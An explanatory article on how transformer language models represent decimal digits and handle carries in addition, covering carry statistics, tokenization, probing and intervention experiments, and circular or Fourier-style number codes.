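# How transformers represent decimal digits and handle carries in addition

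## What is a carry, and why is it hard for a model that writes from left to right?

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Given the text "147 + 255 =", a transformer can usually continue with "402" without a calculator or written working, so it must do the addition in the numbers it computes internally before producing its output. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the procedure a network follows from those internal numbers. Addition is a convenient test case because the right answer to any sum is easy to compute and, as Quirke, Neo and Barez point out in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), researchers know beforehand that the difficulty lies in carries that run through several columns.

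Researchers study the same arithmetic in two kinds of transformer. Some train very small models only on arithmetic, which makes it feasible to work out what most of the network does. Others study pretrained language models, which learned addition as a by-product of learning to predict text and are less completely understood.

### Columns, totals and carries

Call the numbers in an addition its operands, and write them one under another so that units stand over units and tens over tens. The digits in one column add up to the column sum. The rest follows from three formulas, which Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, set out for any number of operands:

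- column total = column sum + incoming carry
- answer digit = column total mod 10
- outgoing carry = column total ÷ 10, rounded down

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, which is just the last digit. Nothing comes into the units column, so its incoming carry is 0. A carry out of the leftmost column becomes an extra digit at the front of the answer. Here is 147 + 255, worked from the right:

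| Column | Column sum | Carry in | Column total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In 255 + 147 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, which is not enough to carry, but the 1 carried from the units makes 10, so a 1 is carried into the hundreds. A carry that passes in this way through one or more columns that would not have carried without it is called a carry cascade. Because of the cascade, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column of the sum. Changing 255 to 252 makes the answer 399, with every digit different.

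### How often columns carry

With two operands, a carry is never more than 1, since the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less therefore never carries, even if it receives a carry. A column that sums to 10 or more always carries, and one that sums to exactly 9 carries only if it receives a carry. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less, 45 sum to 10 or more, and 10 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0) sum to 9. The accurate small transformers that Quirke and colleagues analyzed sort columns into these three groups as a step in computing the exact answer.

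Two random digits have a 10% chance of summing to 9, because ten of the 100 possible pairs make 9, while only one makes 0 and only one makes 18. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel and colleagues, implies a lower figure of one in nineteen, or about 5%, because it treats all nineteen possible column sums, 0 to 18, as equally likely.

These frequencies determine how often a carry arrives. Let p be the chance that a carry comes into a column well away from the right-hand edge. Of all columns, 45% always send a carry on, and the 10% that sum to 9 do so only if they receive one. In the long run the chance of a carry going out must equal the chance of one coming in, so p = 0.45 + 0.10p, which gives p = 0.5. The chance approaches one half quickly, going from 45% out of the units column to 49.5% out of the tens and 49.95% out of the hundreds. In *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, Diaconis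 and Fulman (2008) credit the mathematician John Holte with the general form of this result, in which half of all columns carry whatever the base.

A column's digits are independent of the carry arriving from the right, so the share of columns that sum to 9 and also receive a carry is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%. These columns pass the carry on to the next column, which is how a cascade forms. Long cascades are rare, since a carry runs through two given neighbouring columns 0.5% of the time and through three 0.05% of the time. But long numbers often produce at least one column that sums to 9. With ten columns, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%.

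By the same numbers, looking one column to the right is enough to know whether a carry is coming 90% of the time, looking two columns is enough 99% of the time, and looking three is enough 99.9% of the time. A procedure that checked only the next column, and guessed at random whenever its digits summed to 9, would still get the carry right about 95% of the time, and a test on random sums would barely expose the flaw. Baeumel and colleagues argue that pretrained language models do something close to this (the one-digit lookahead hypothesis).

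More operands make the problem harder. With n operands (for n up to ten), the carry can be anything from 0 to n − 1, and in a long sum it averages (n − 1)/2. For three operands, Diaconis and Fulman give a carry of 0 in a sixth of columns, 1 in two thirds and 2 in the remaining sixth. In their companion paper, *Carries, shuffling, and symmetric functions* (2009), a sum of three 50-digit numbers has carries of 0, 1 and 2 in 12%, 80% and 8% of columns, about as close to those fractions as one could expect from fifty columns.

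Columns whose carry depends on their neighbours also become more common. With four operands, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so if its digits sum to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, the carry it produces depends on the carry it receives. The last digit of a sum of random digits is itself random, so this happens in 30% of columns, compared with 10% for two operands. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for instance, the tens digits sum to 28, which alone would carry 2 to the hundreds. But the units sum to 21 and carry 2 to the tens, which raises the tens total to 30 and the carry to the hundreds to 3. The answer is 901, but without the carry from the units it would start with 8.

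### Writing the answer from the wrong end

People add from the right because carries come from the right. A language model writes in reading order, so it has to write the 4 of 402 first. Each run of the network produces one token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to interpretability for non-experts, explains that a run can use only the trained weights and the text so far. When the model produces the 4, it has not yet written the 0 or the 2, and no carry has been written down. A single run therefore has to work out that the units carry, that the tens sum to 9, and that the carry therefore reaches the hundreds. In 555 + 448 = 1003, an example from Quirke and colleagues, even the number of digits in the answer depends on the units.

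Writing the answer backwards removes this difficulty. If the model writes the units digit first, each step needs only two digits and the carry from the previous step, whereas writing the leading digit first requires it to learn a function of every digit in both operands. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) makes this argument and reports that reversed output helped, with models jumping abruptly from failure to perfect three-digit addition.

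Writing the answer in reverse, units digit first, does not always help. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers of about ten million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000, and the models that wrote the leading digit first learned faster overall. In both formats, the models learned the highest digit first and worked downwards, the opposite of the schoolbook order. The proposed explanation is that the operands' hundreds digits correlate with the leading digit of the answer, whereas no single operand digit predicts a lower answer digit unless the carry out of that column is also known. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of the reversed training answers with a random one, and the models then failed to learn the lower digits, even though adding on paper does not require the thousands digit to find the lower ones. An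 order that makes a sum easy to compute may therefore not be the easiest to learn. Even so, a model that writes the leading digit first still needs the carry from columns it has not yet written to get that digit right.

### One digit or three to a token

How many digits a model must work out in one run depends on its tokens. Mistral, Gemma 2 and the Qwen models read and write numbers one digit at a time, so they need three runs to write 402. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, so they write 402 as a single token and must get all three digits right in one run.

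Bigger tokens move the carry problem to the boundaries between tokens. To add 111382 and 111634, Llama 3 writes 223 and then 016. The 3 in 223 depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through a hundreds column whose digits sum to 9. We can think of this as addition in base 1,000. Half of the groups still carry, because that share does not depend on the base, but only one pair of groups in a thousand sums to exactly 999, so that whether it carries depends on the group to its right.

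A network that receives 382 as a single token may still process the 3, the 8 and the 2 separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) therefore concentrates on models with multi-digit tokens. If such a model processes digits separately, the separation must come from its internal structure, since its input never split them.

For longer numbers, it also matters where the tokenizer splits the digits. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate this with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three from the left, which gives 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 for the operands and 118|315|36 for the answer. Because the answer is one digit longer, its first token starts at the ten millions, while the operands' first tokens start at the millions. As a result, no answer token covers the same places as the operand tokens in the same position. When the numbers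 are split from the right, the sum becomes 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536, and the tokens line up by place value.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that splits numbers into tokens from the right for this reason. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 appear to split them from the left. In measurements from September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that as a number got longer, its token count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on. The measurements were of token counts, not token boundaries, so the grouping is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

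### Inside the network

At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In "147 + 255 =", the stream at the equals sign starts with no information about 147 or 255, and by the last layer it must contain enough to predict 4, the first digit of 402.

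An attention head reads from the residual stream at one position and writes to the stream at another. In 147 + 255, for example, one head might bring information about the two tens digits, 4 and 5, to the equals sign. In language models of this type, a head cannot read from later tokens, so the model can't compute any column sum until the second operand appears. With single-digit tokens, the last digit to appear is the units digit, which is where a cascade of carries like the one in this example begins.

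MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward part of each layer, do most of the computing within a position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as moving information between positions and MLP layers as processing what arrives. A neuron that activates only when the two tens digits sum to 10 or more would detect a carry. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models contain anything that simple.

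### Reading a model and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations, the internal numbers at a given layer and position. To look for the tens digit of the answer, they record the residual stream at the equals sign for thousands of sums, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

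In a later paper, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained four-layer transformers to write three-digit sums one digit at a time, and probed their internal representations for digits not yet written. When the models wrote the units first, probes at the final layer identified the second answer digit with only 11% or 12% accuracy, depending on how the model read its input. When the models wrote the hundreds first, accuracy rose to 29% in those that read single digits and to 69% in those that read each operand as one token. For the third digit, accuracy rose from 10% to 13% in the single-digit models and from 18% to 56% in the others.

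Training scores these models only on the next token, so it doesn't directly reward them for working out later digits in advance. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models work ahead as far as the current digit requires. The figures are consistent with this, although 13% is barely better than guessing.

A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can pick up the information, but not that the model uses it. A low score doesn't prove the information is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe cannot read. As *PatchLens* explains, finding out what a model uses requires modifying an activation and measuring how the output changes.

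Researchers use ablation to test what a component does. They remove it, or replace its output with an average over many prompts, and see what the model can no longer do. If a model without a certain head still answers 231 + 124 correctly but gives 302 instead of 402 for 147 + 255, that head probably helps deliver the carry into the hundreds. But if two heads do the same job, removing one may change nothing. Quirke and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a small model that both adds and subtracts. Several of its heads deliver the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. Replacing the output of any one of them had almost no effect, while replacing the whole group's output flipped the answer digit every time.

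An interchange intervention can test a more specific prediction. Researchers run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, copy selected activations from the source run into the base run, and look at the new answer. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues used 347 + 231 = 578 as the base, where the tens digits sum to 7 and nothing carries, and 347 + 482 = 829 as the source, where they sum to 12. They copied the activations of a group of MLP neurons associated with the tens digit. If those neurons transmit the carry, the first digit of the base answer should change from 5 to 6.

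This is a good test because neither correct answer begins with a 6, so a 6 can arise only if the model combines the hundreds digits of one prompt with the carry of the other. Across 200 such interventions on Gemma 2 9B, a good part of the probability moved from 5 to 6, so the digit the model writes depends on those neurons' activations. A swap tests only the activations it replaces, so other parts of the network may also transmit the carry.

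## Can each decimal digit be read from a model's internal state and changed there?

To add column by column, a model needs each number's hundreds, tens and units digits separately. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to read those digits from two pretrained models and then tried to change them one at a time. They started from the kinds of mistakes models make.

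### Mistakes in a single digit

Levy and Geva gave Meta's Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model of this kind is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. This suggests that the model doesn't store the total as a single quantity, since small disturbances to that quantity would produce answers close to the right one, such as 831 or 834. OpenAI's GPT-4o made similar mistakes, but it failed often enough to study only on sums of 15 or 20 numbers.

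Llama 3 writes any answer up to 999 as one token, so a wrong middle digit can't come from the model losing its place between written digits. It could come from a wrong carry. In the example, the units digits sum to 23, and carrying 1 instead of 2 would give 823. These errors suggest that the model works on digits, but they don't show that it stores the operands as digits.

In a second test, which involved no carries, Levy and Geva took all pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171, and asked Llama 3 8B which was larger. The model was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. The error rate was highest for the hundreds, even though those numbers are furthest apart and would be the easiest to tell apart on a number line.

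### Reading a digit as an angle

The probes in this study place the digits on a circle, with digit t in base b at the point (cos 2πt/b, sin 2πt/b). In base ten, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0.

Each layer has one probe for the units, one for the tens and so on. A probe is a linear map that turns the residual stream, a vector of 4,096 numbers in these models, into two coordinates. Training brings the map's outputs as close as possible to the right points on the circle. To read a digit from a new number, the researchers multiply the output's angle by b/2π and round to a whole digit.

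Here is how the probes might read 375, with made-up outputs:

| Place | Digit | Target angle | Target point | Probe output | Angle of output | Digit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) | (−0.25, 0.90) | 105.5° | 2.9, so 3 |
| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.40, −0.85) | 244.8° | 6.8, so 7 |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) | (−0.90, 0.10) | 173.7° | 4.8, so 5 |

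Only the angle matters, and an error of less than 18 degrees does no harm.

Levy and Geva fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. The test set is essential because a linear map with 4,096 inputs can fit 1,800 examples even if their labels are random. A number counted as correct only if the probes got all its digits right.

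| Base | Most digits in a number up to 2,000 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 84% | 98% |
| 7 | 4 | 8% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 13 | 3 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 2,000 (whole value) | 1 | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

The averages cover layer 3 and above. In the other bases from 2 to 14, they never exceed 16%.

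The scoring penalizes small bases because a number near 2,000 has eleven binary digits, and one wrong digit makes the whole number count as wrong. But base 13 needs fewer digits than base ten, and its accuracy is only 6%. Base 5 is the one exception, which Levy and Geva don't explain. A likely reason is that 5 divides 10, so a number's last decimal digit determines its last base-5 digit, the last two determine the last two, and so on. The same is true of base 2, but there the probe has to get up to eleven digits right.

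A model can hold some information about a number's digits in a base even when probes rarely get all of them right. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B's number embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network. The probes could tell almost perfectly what remainder a number leaves when divided by 3, which is its last digit in base 3. Yet Levy and Geva's probes got all the base-3 digits right only 6% of the time. Base ten stands out because their probes can read every position.

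The attempt to read the whole value failed because a single circle is too coarse. With 2,000 positions on the circle, neighbours are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a slight error gives the wrong number. The value is there, however. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that combines many waves of different lengths, and in most of the models they tested it read the values of 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings.

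### Why single-token numbers make this surprising

Probes read the digits of a number from Llama 3's internal state about as well as from Mistral 7B's. We might expect Mistral to keep digits apart, because it receives them one at a time. Llama 3 receives 375 and 475 as single tokens, and nothing in the input marks them as sharing a 7 and a 5, so it must have learned that they share these digits from the way people use numbers in text.

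Levy and Geva suggest two reasons why a model would learn a digit code. Much of what it predicts in training depends on the digits of a number, and the code tolerates noise. If the model stored a number as a single magnitude, a 1% disturbance would turn 120 into 121, but a 1% disturbance to a single digit is too small to change it into another.

Having to write a whole number as one token may also push a model to represent the number's separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit sums. In those that wrote the answer as one token, linear probes could read all three answer digits at the equals sign. In one type of model, circular probes failed to find the answer digits even though the model added well, so digits don't have to lie on a circle.

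Levy and Geva also tested their Llama 3 8B probes on number words from "zero" to "fifty", which the probes had not been trained on. At the best layer, the probes read 69% of the words correctly. This is well below their score on numerals, but it suggests that the code represents more than how a number is written.

### The earlier discovery of the units digit

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, had already found part of this code while studying attention heads that move an item to the next in its series, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they examined the output of the first MLP layer, which one of these heads takes as input.

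They broke this output down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. For each number, they looked for the direction that mattered most for finding the next number. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 23 and 93, usually shared that direction. Two other methods gave similar results. Among the 16 neurons that mattered most for counting up, the most common pattern was to fire at every tenth number. A linear probe trained to read the last digit of numerals also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other tokens, including months (it read "February" as 2), weekdays and letters.

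Gould and colleagues then edited the code. When they subtracted the direction for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head produced "eighth", as expected. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, which Gould and colleagues attribute to these heads' bias towards larger numbers. Edits to weekdays and letters did not work at all. The study covered only the units digit, whereas adding 147 and 255 requires the tens and hundreds as well.

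### Turning a digit halfway round the circle

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digits that the probes read. They gave it prompts of the form "x + 0 =", which it normally answers with x, and changed one digit of x inside the network. Flipping the sign of both coordinates of a point on the circle moves it to the opposite side, which in base ten adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should turn the 7 into a 2 and make the model answer 325.

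They made the change at layer 3, where the probes already read digits well. They removed the part of the number's vector that lies along the probe's two directions, then added it back reversed and multiplied by 19. They chose 19 because, in a search, it was the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They repeated the edit for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
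|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" means roughly that the edited digit was off by no more than one, for example 335 instead of 325. An edit that treats numbers as points on a line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for picking a number at random.

An exact hit requires the edited digit to move by 5 and the other digits to stay the same. The 10% to 15% rate of exact hits is far above chance, so the two directions must have some influence on the digit the model writes. A random number would fall within 100 of the target about a fifth of the time, so the 47% for the hundreds is weaker evidence than it looks. It would fall within 10 only about 2% of the time, so near misses that close are stronger evidence.

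The edit still missed its exact target at least 85% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that this may be because the model also holds the number in other forms that the edit doesn't change, or because some of the information has moved to other token positions before layer 3.

A later experiment on the same model makes part of the second explanation unlikely. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, copied activations from one three-digit addition into another. At any layer up to 16, replacing the activations of every token except the last made the model give the other problem's answer about 99% of the time, while replacing only the last token's activations never did. So at layer 3, almost none of the information that determines the answer can have reached the last token, though it could still have spread to the tokens in between, such as the plus sign.

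The other explanation, that the model represents the number in more than one form, fits the near misses. The model may separately represent whether the units digit is odd or even, which Fu and colleagues could read perfectly from Llama 3 8B's embeddings. Adding 5 always switches a digit between odd and even, but an edit to the base-ten circle might leave that separate representation unchanged. The conflict could then push the answer to a neighbouring digit. Levy and Geva did not test this guess.

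The size of the edit is another weakness. Enlarging part of a vector 19 times takes the network well outside its normal range, and the study didn't compare this edit with an equally large push in a random direction. The best directions for reading a digit may also differ from the ones that later layers use. The experiment supports the claim that digit information on these circles affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the circles are the model's main way of storing numbers. Levy and Geva say there may be several redundant codes.

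### Reading digits in other models

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used circular and other probes to read digits from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that reads one digit per token, at the equals sign in three-digit additions. At layer 5, small neural networks used as probes read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, depending on the digit. The first digit of the answer became readable only in later layers, and the circular probe reached about 92% accuracy in the last few. A probe that placed the digits on a line did badly, but an ordinary classifier with one output per digit did as well as the circular probe, so these results don't prove that the digits lie on a circle.

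Sun and colleagues chose the sums so that the model got about half of them wrong. They could still train the probes to read the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. A model's internal state can thus contain good evidence about the right digit even when the model outputs a different one. Sun and colleagues caution that the probe may be refining partial, noisy information rather than reading a finished answer. Results on Phi-3, a Microsoft model that splits numbers differently, agreed with those on Gemma.

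Probes can read the last digit in models of very different sizes. Fu and colleagues tested the embeddings of eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their probes scored above 99 for the last digit in every model. They also probed the middle layers of seven models on numbers of up to six digits, which these models split into two or three tokens. The scores were 98 to 100 for the last digit, 96 to 100 for the last two and 88 to 99 for the last three. The probe for the last two digits picks one of a hundred values, so its score doesn't show that a model represents each digit separately.

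Base ten is less special in DeepSeek-V3, the largest of these models. The probes scored 84 there on the remainder after division by 7, which was close to unreadable in the other seven models, and 92 on the remainder after division by 9. A larger model may store more facts about each number.

Most of these experiments use bare numbers or sums. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) probed numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking, and read the whole value with over 90% accuracy in most layers of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on such sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both. Levy and Geva trained their probes on bare numbers, so their accuracy figures may not hold for numbers in running text.

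### Changing digits in the answer

Later edits have been more precise than the half-turn, but they act on the answer rather than an operand. Yan worked on Llama 3 8B after layer 16, where the last token alone determines the answer. To change 423 into 453, Yan subtracted a direction for "tens digit 2" from that token's vector and added one for "tens digit 5". Each direction is the average vector for sums with that digit minus the average for sums with other digits.

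These edits worked when Yan had learned the directions from sums with the same hundreds digit, here a 4. With directions from sums with another hundreds digit, the success rate fell sharply. Rotating the directions by a suitable amount largely restored it, while a random rotation did not. The tens digit can therefore be changed separately, but the directions needed to change it depend on the hundreds digit. A single pair of directions for all numbers, like Levy and Geva's, does not account for this dependence. That may not explain their low success rate, though, because the directions for different hundreds digits were still nearly parallel at layer 17 and diverged only in later layers.

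Other researchers have changed single answer digits by replacing groups of neurons, as in *Modular Arithmetic*. The edits in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) changed a whole number instead of one digit. The researchers took circles learned from additions and set them to encode a number they chose. This also steered a Llama model's answers about hours, months and weekdays.

In the most recent test, *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied additions and subtractions with results below 100 in Gemma 4 12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. Near the end of the network, just before the model writes the first digit, they found a small set of 22 directions that controls the answer well. They split these into 9 that influence the digit the model is about to write and 13 that have almost no effect on it.

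They then combined the two parts from different problems. For example, they set the 9 directions as for an answer of 52 and the other 13 as for 67. The model wrote the mixed number, here 57, in 51.6% of such cases. When both parts came from the same problem, it wrote that problem's answer 74.5% of the time. Replacing only the 9 directions gave the mixed number in 7.5% of cases. The tens and units of the answer therefore depend on different parts of the model's internal state. Juan and colleagues found the same separation in Ministral 3 14B, a model from Mistral.

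But the 13 directions hold more than a units digit. The researchers could usually pick out the whole number from 20 candidates using these directions alone. Circles also explain less in Gemma 4 12B than in older models. When Juan and colleagues kept only the 11 most wave-like of the 22 directions, they recovered 23% of the effect on the answer in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

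## Do models also store numbers in ways that are not digit by digit?

Levy and Geva suggested that their edits often failed because Llama 3 8B also holds numbers in other forms. Researchers have found two such forms. One is a position along a line, which gives a number's approximate size, and the other is a set of waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The waves matter more here because a model that used them could do much of its adding without carrying.

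### Approximate size along a line

The simplest alternative to storing digits would be to store a number's size along one direction of the residual stream, with larger numbers further out. Zhu, Dai and Sui looked for such a direction in two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). They gave the models addition problems with two- to ten-digit numbers and trained linear probes to predict each operand's base-2 logarithm, which rises by 1 whenever the number doubles. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer.

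That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm. A probe that detected only length would therefore score almost as well, and at the first layer of Llama 2 7B the readings depended mainly on length. The readings were better in the middle layers, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the true value. For 4,712, an error of 1% is 47, so even a reading within that range leaves the last two digits in doubt.

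To test whether Mistral 7B uses this direction, Zhu and colleagues pushed the model's activations along it during four-digit additions, counting any larger answer as a success. The push worked best at layers 14 to 19, where the answer became larger in 73% of cases, far more often than with a control push. The direction therefore influences the size of the answer, but the test doesn't show that the model can use it to find an exact sum.

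Another experiment in the same study supports digit-by-digit storage. While the model added 5678 + 1234, the researchers replaced the layer-8 activations at one digit of 5678 with those from a 9 in the same place. Replacing the 6 changed the answer from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Replacing the 7 changed it to 6932, which is 5698 + 1234. At layer 8, then, each operand digit still affects the answer through its own token.

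Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the internal vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The distances fitted a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, much better than an evenly spaced one. The logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. This comparison is weak evidence about a digit code, which represents which digits a number has, not how many. The test numbers could also hardly have revealed a units circle, because among the 17 from 10 upwards, the number 15 is the only one that does not end in 0.

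A logarithmic line is suited to comparing numbers, not to adding them, because the logarithms of two numbers add up to the logarithm of their product. An evenly spaced line would have to be extremely precise to be used for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a line to the vectors for 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions on the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

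### Waves of several lengths

A wave code identifies a number by its position in several repeating cycles. Each cycle is a circle, and the number n sits at 360n/T degrees on a circle of period T. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on the circle of period 5, 7 on the circle of period 10 and 17 on the circle of period 100.

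In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260. The model wrote each answer as one token and reached 99.7% accuracy. They then looked at how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers raised the scores of all the numbers close to 108, while others raised the scores of every even number or every number ending in 8.

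To test whether the model needs these patterns, they filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. Waves with a period of about 10 or less are called fast, and the rest slow. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLP layers | From attention layers only | From MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

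Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. The slow waves seem to supply the rough size of the answer, and the fast ones the exact number.

A wave code produces errors in multiples of 10 when its slow waves are slightly inaccurate, which weakens Levy and Geva's argument that such errors are a sign that models work on digits. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were multiples of 10, and they read this as a sign of waves.

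A model's number vectors can contain a wave without encoding numbers in a usable way. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer's, but a probe predicted the last digit from them no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to numbers with the same last digit differing so much in other ways that the groups overlapped.

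The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on base-15 addition, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. A wave code learned from decimal text is therefore tied to base ten, although it contains no separate tens digit.

Not every capable model has clear waves. Kadlčík and colleagues found little wave pattern in the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, an open model that got only 0.05% of additions wrong when the operands were below 500. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, they found four numbers whose embeddings did not fit the pattern and adjusted them to fit. This reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the Llama model benefits from the waves.

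### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two kinds of code by modelling a number's vector in GPT-J as a weighted sum of nine quantities: the number a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term and one cosine-sine pair trace a helix, so they call the version with all four pairs a generalized helix.

To test it, they took an addition and replaced the first operand's vector with the formula's approximation for a different number. They then measured how much the score of the answer to the new sum rose. These are the results at the best layer for each method:

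| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The new number's real vector | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 |

Most of the helix's effect comes from its circles, and the line adds a little. Removing the helix's directions harmed GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But for multiplying by 1.5, the nine directions with the most variation did clearly better than the helix (6.65 against 5.16), so the vectors must also hold something the helix formula leaves out.

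### Adding by rotation

To add two numbers on a circle, we add their angles and drop any full turns. Here is 47 + 38 on the four circles:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Sum of angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, so 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, so 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 |

On paper, 7 + 8 makes 15, and the carried 1 turns 4 + 3 into 8. On the period-100 circle, the 7 and the 8 contribute 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, which add up to 54 degrees, or one and a half tens. The angle already includes the extra ten, so no separate step has to detect or pass on a carry.

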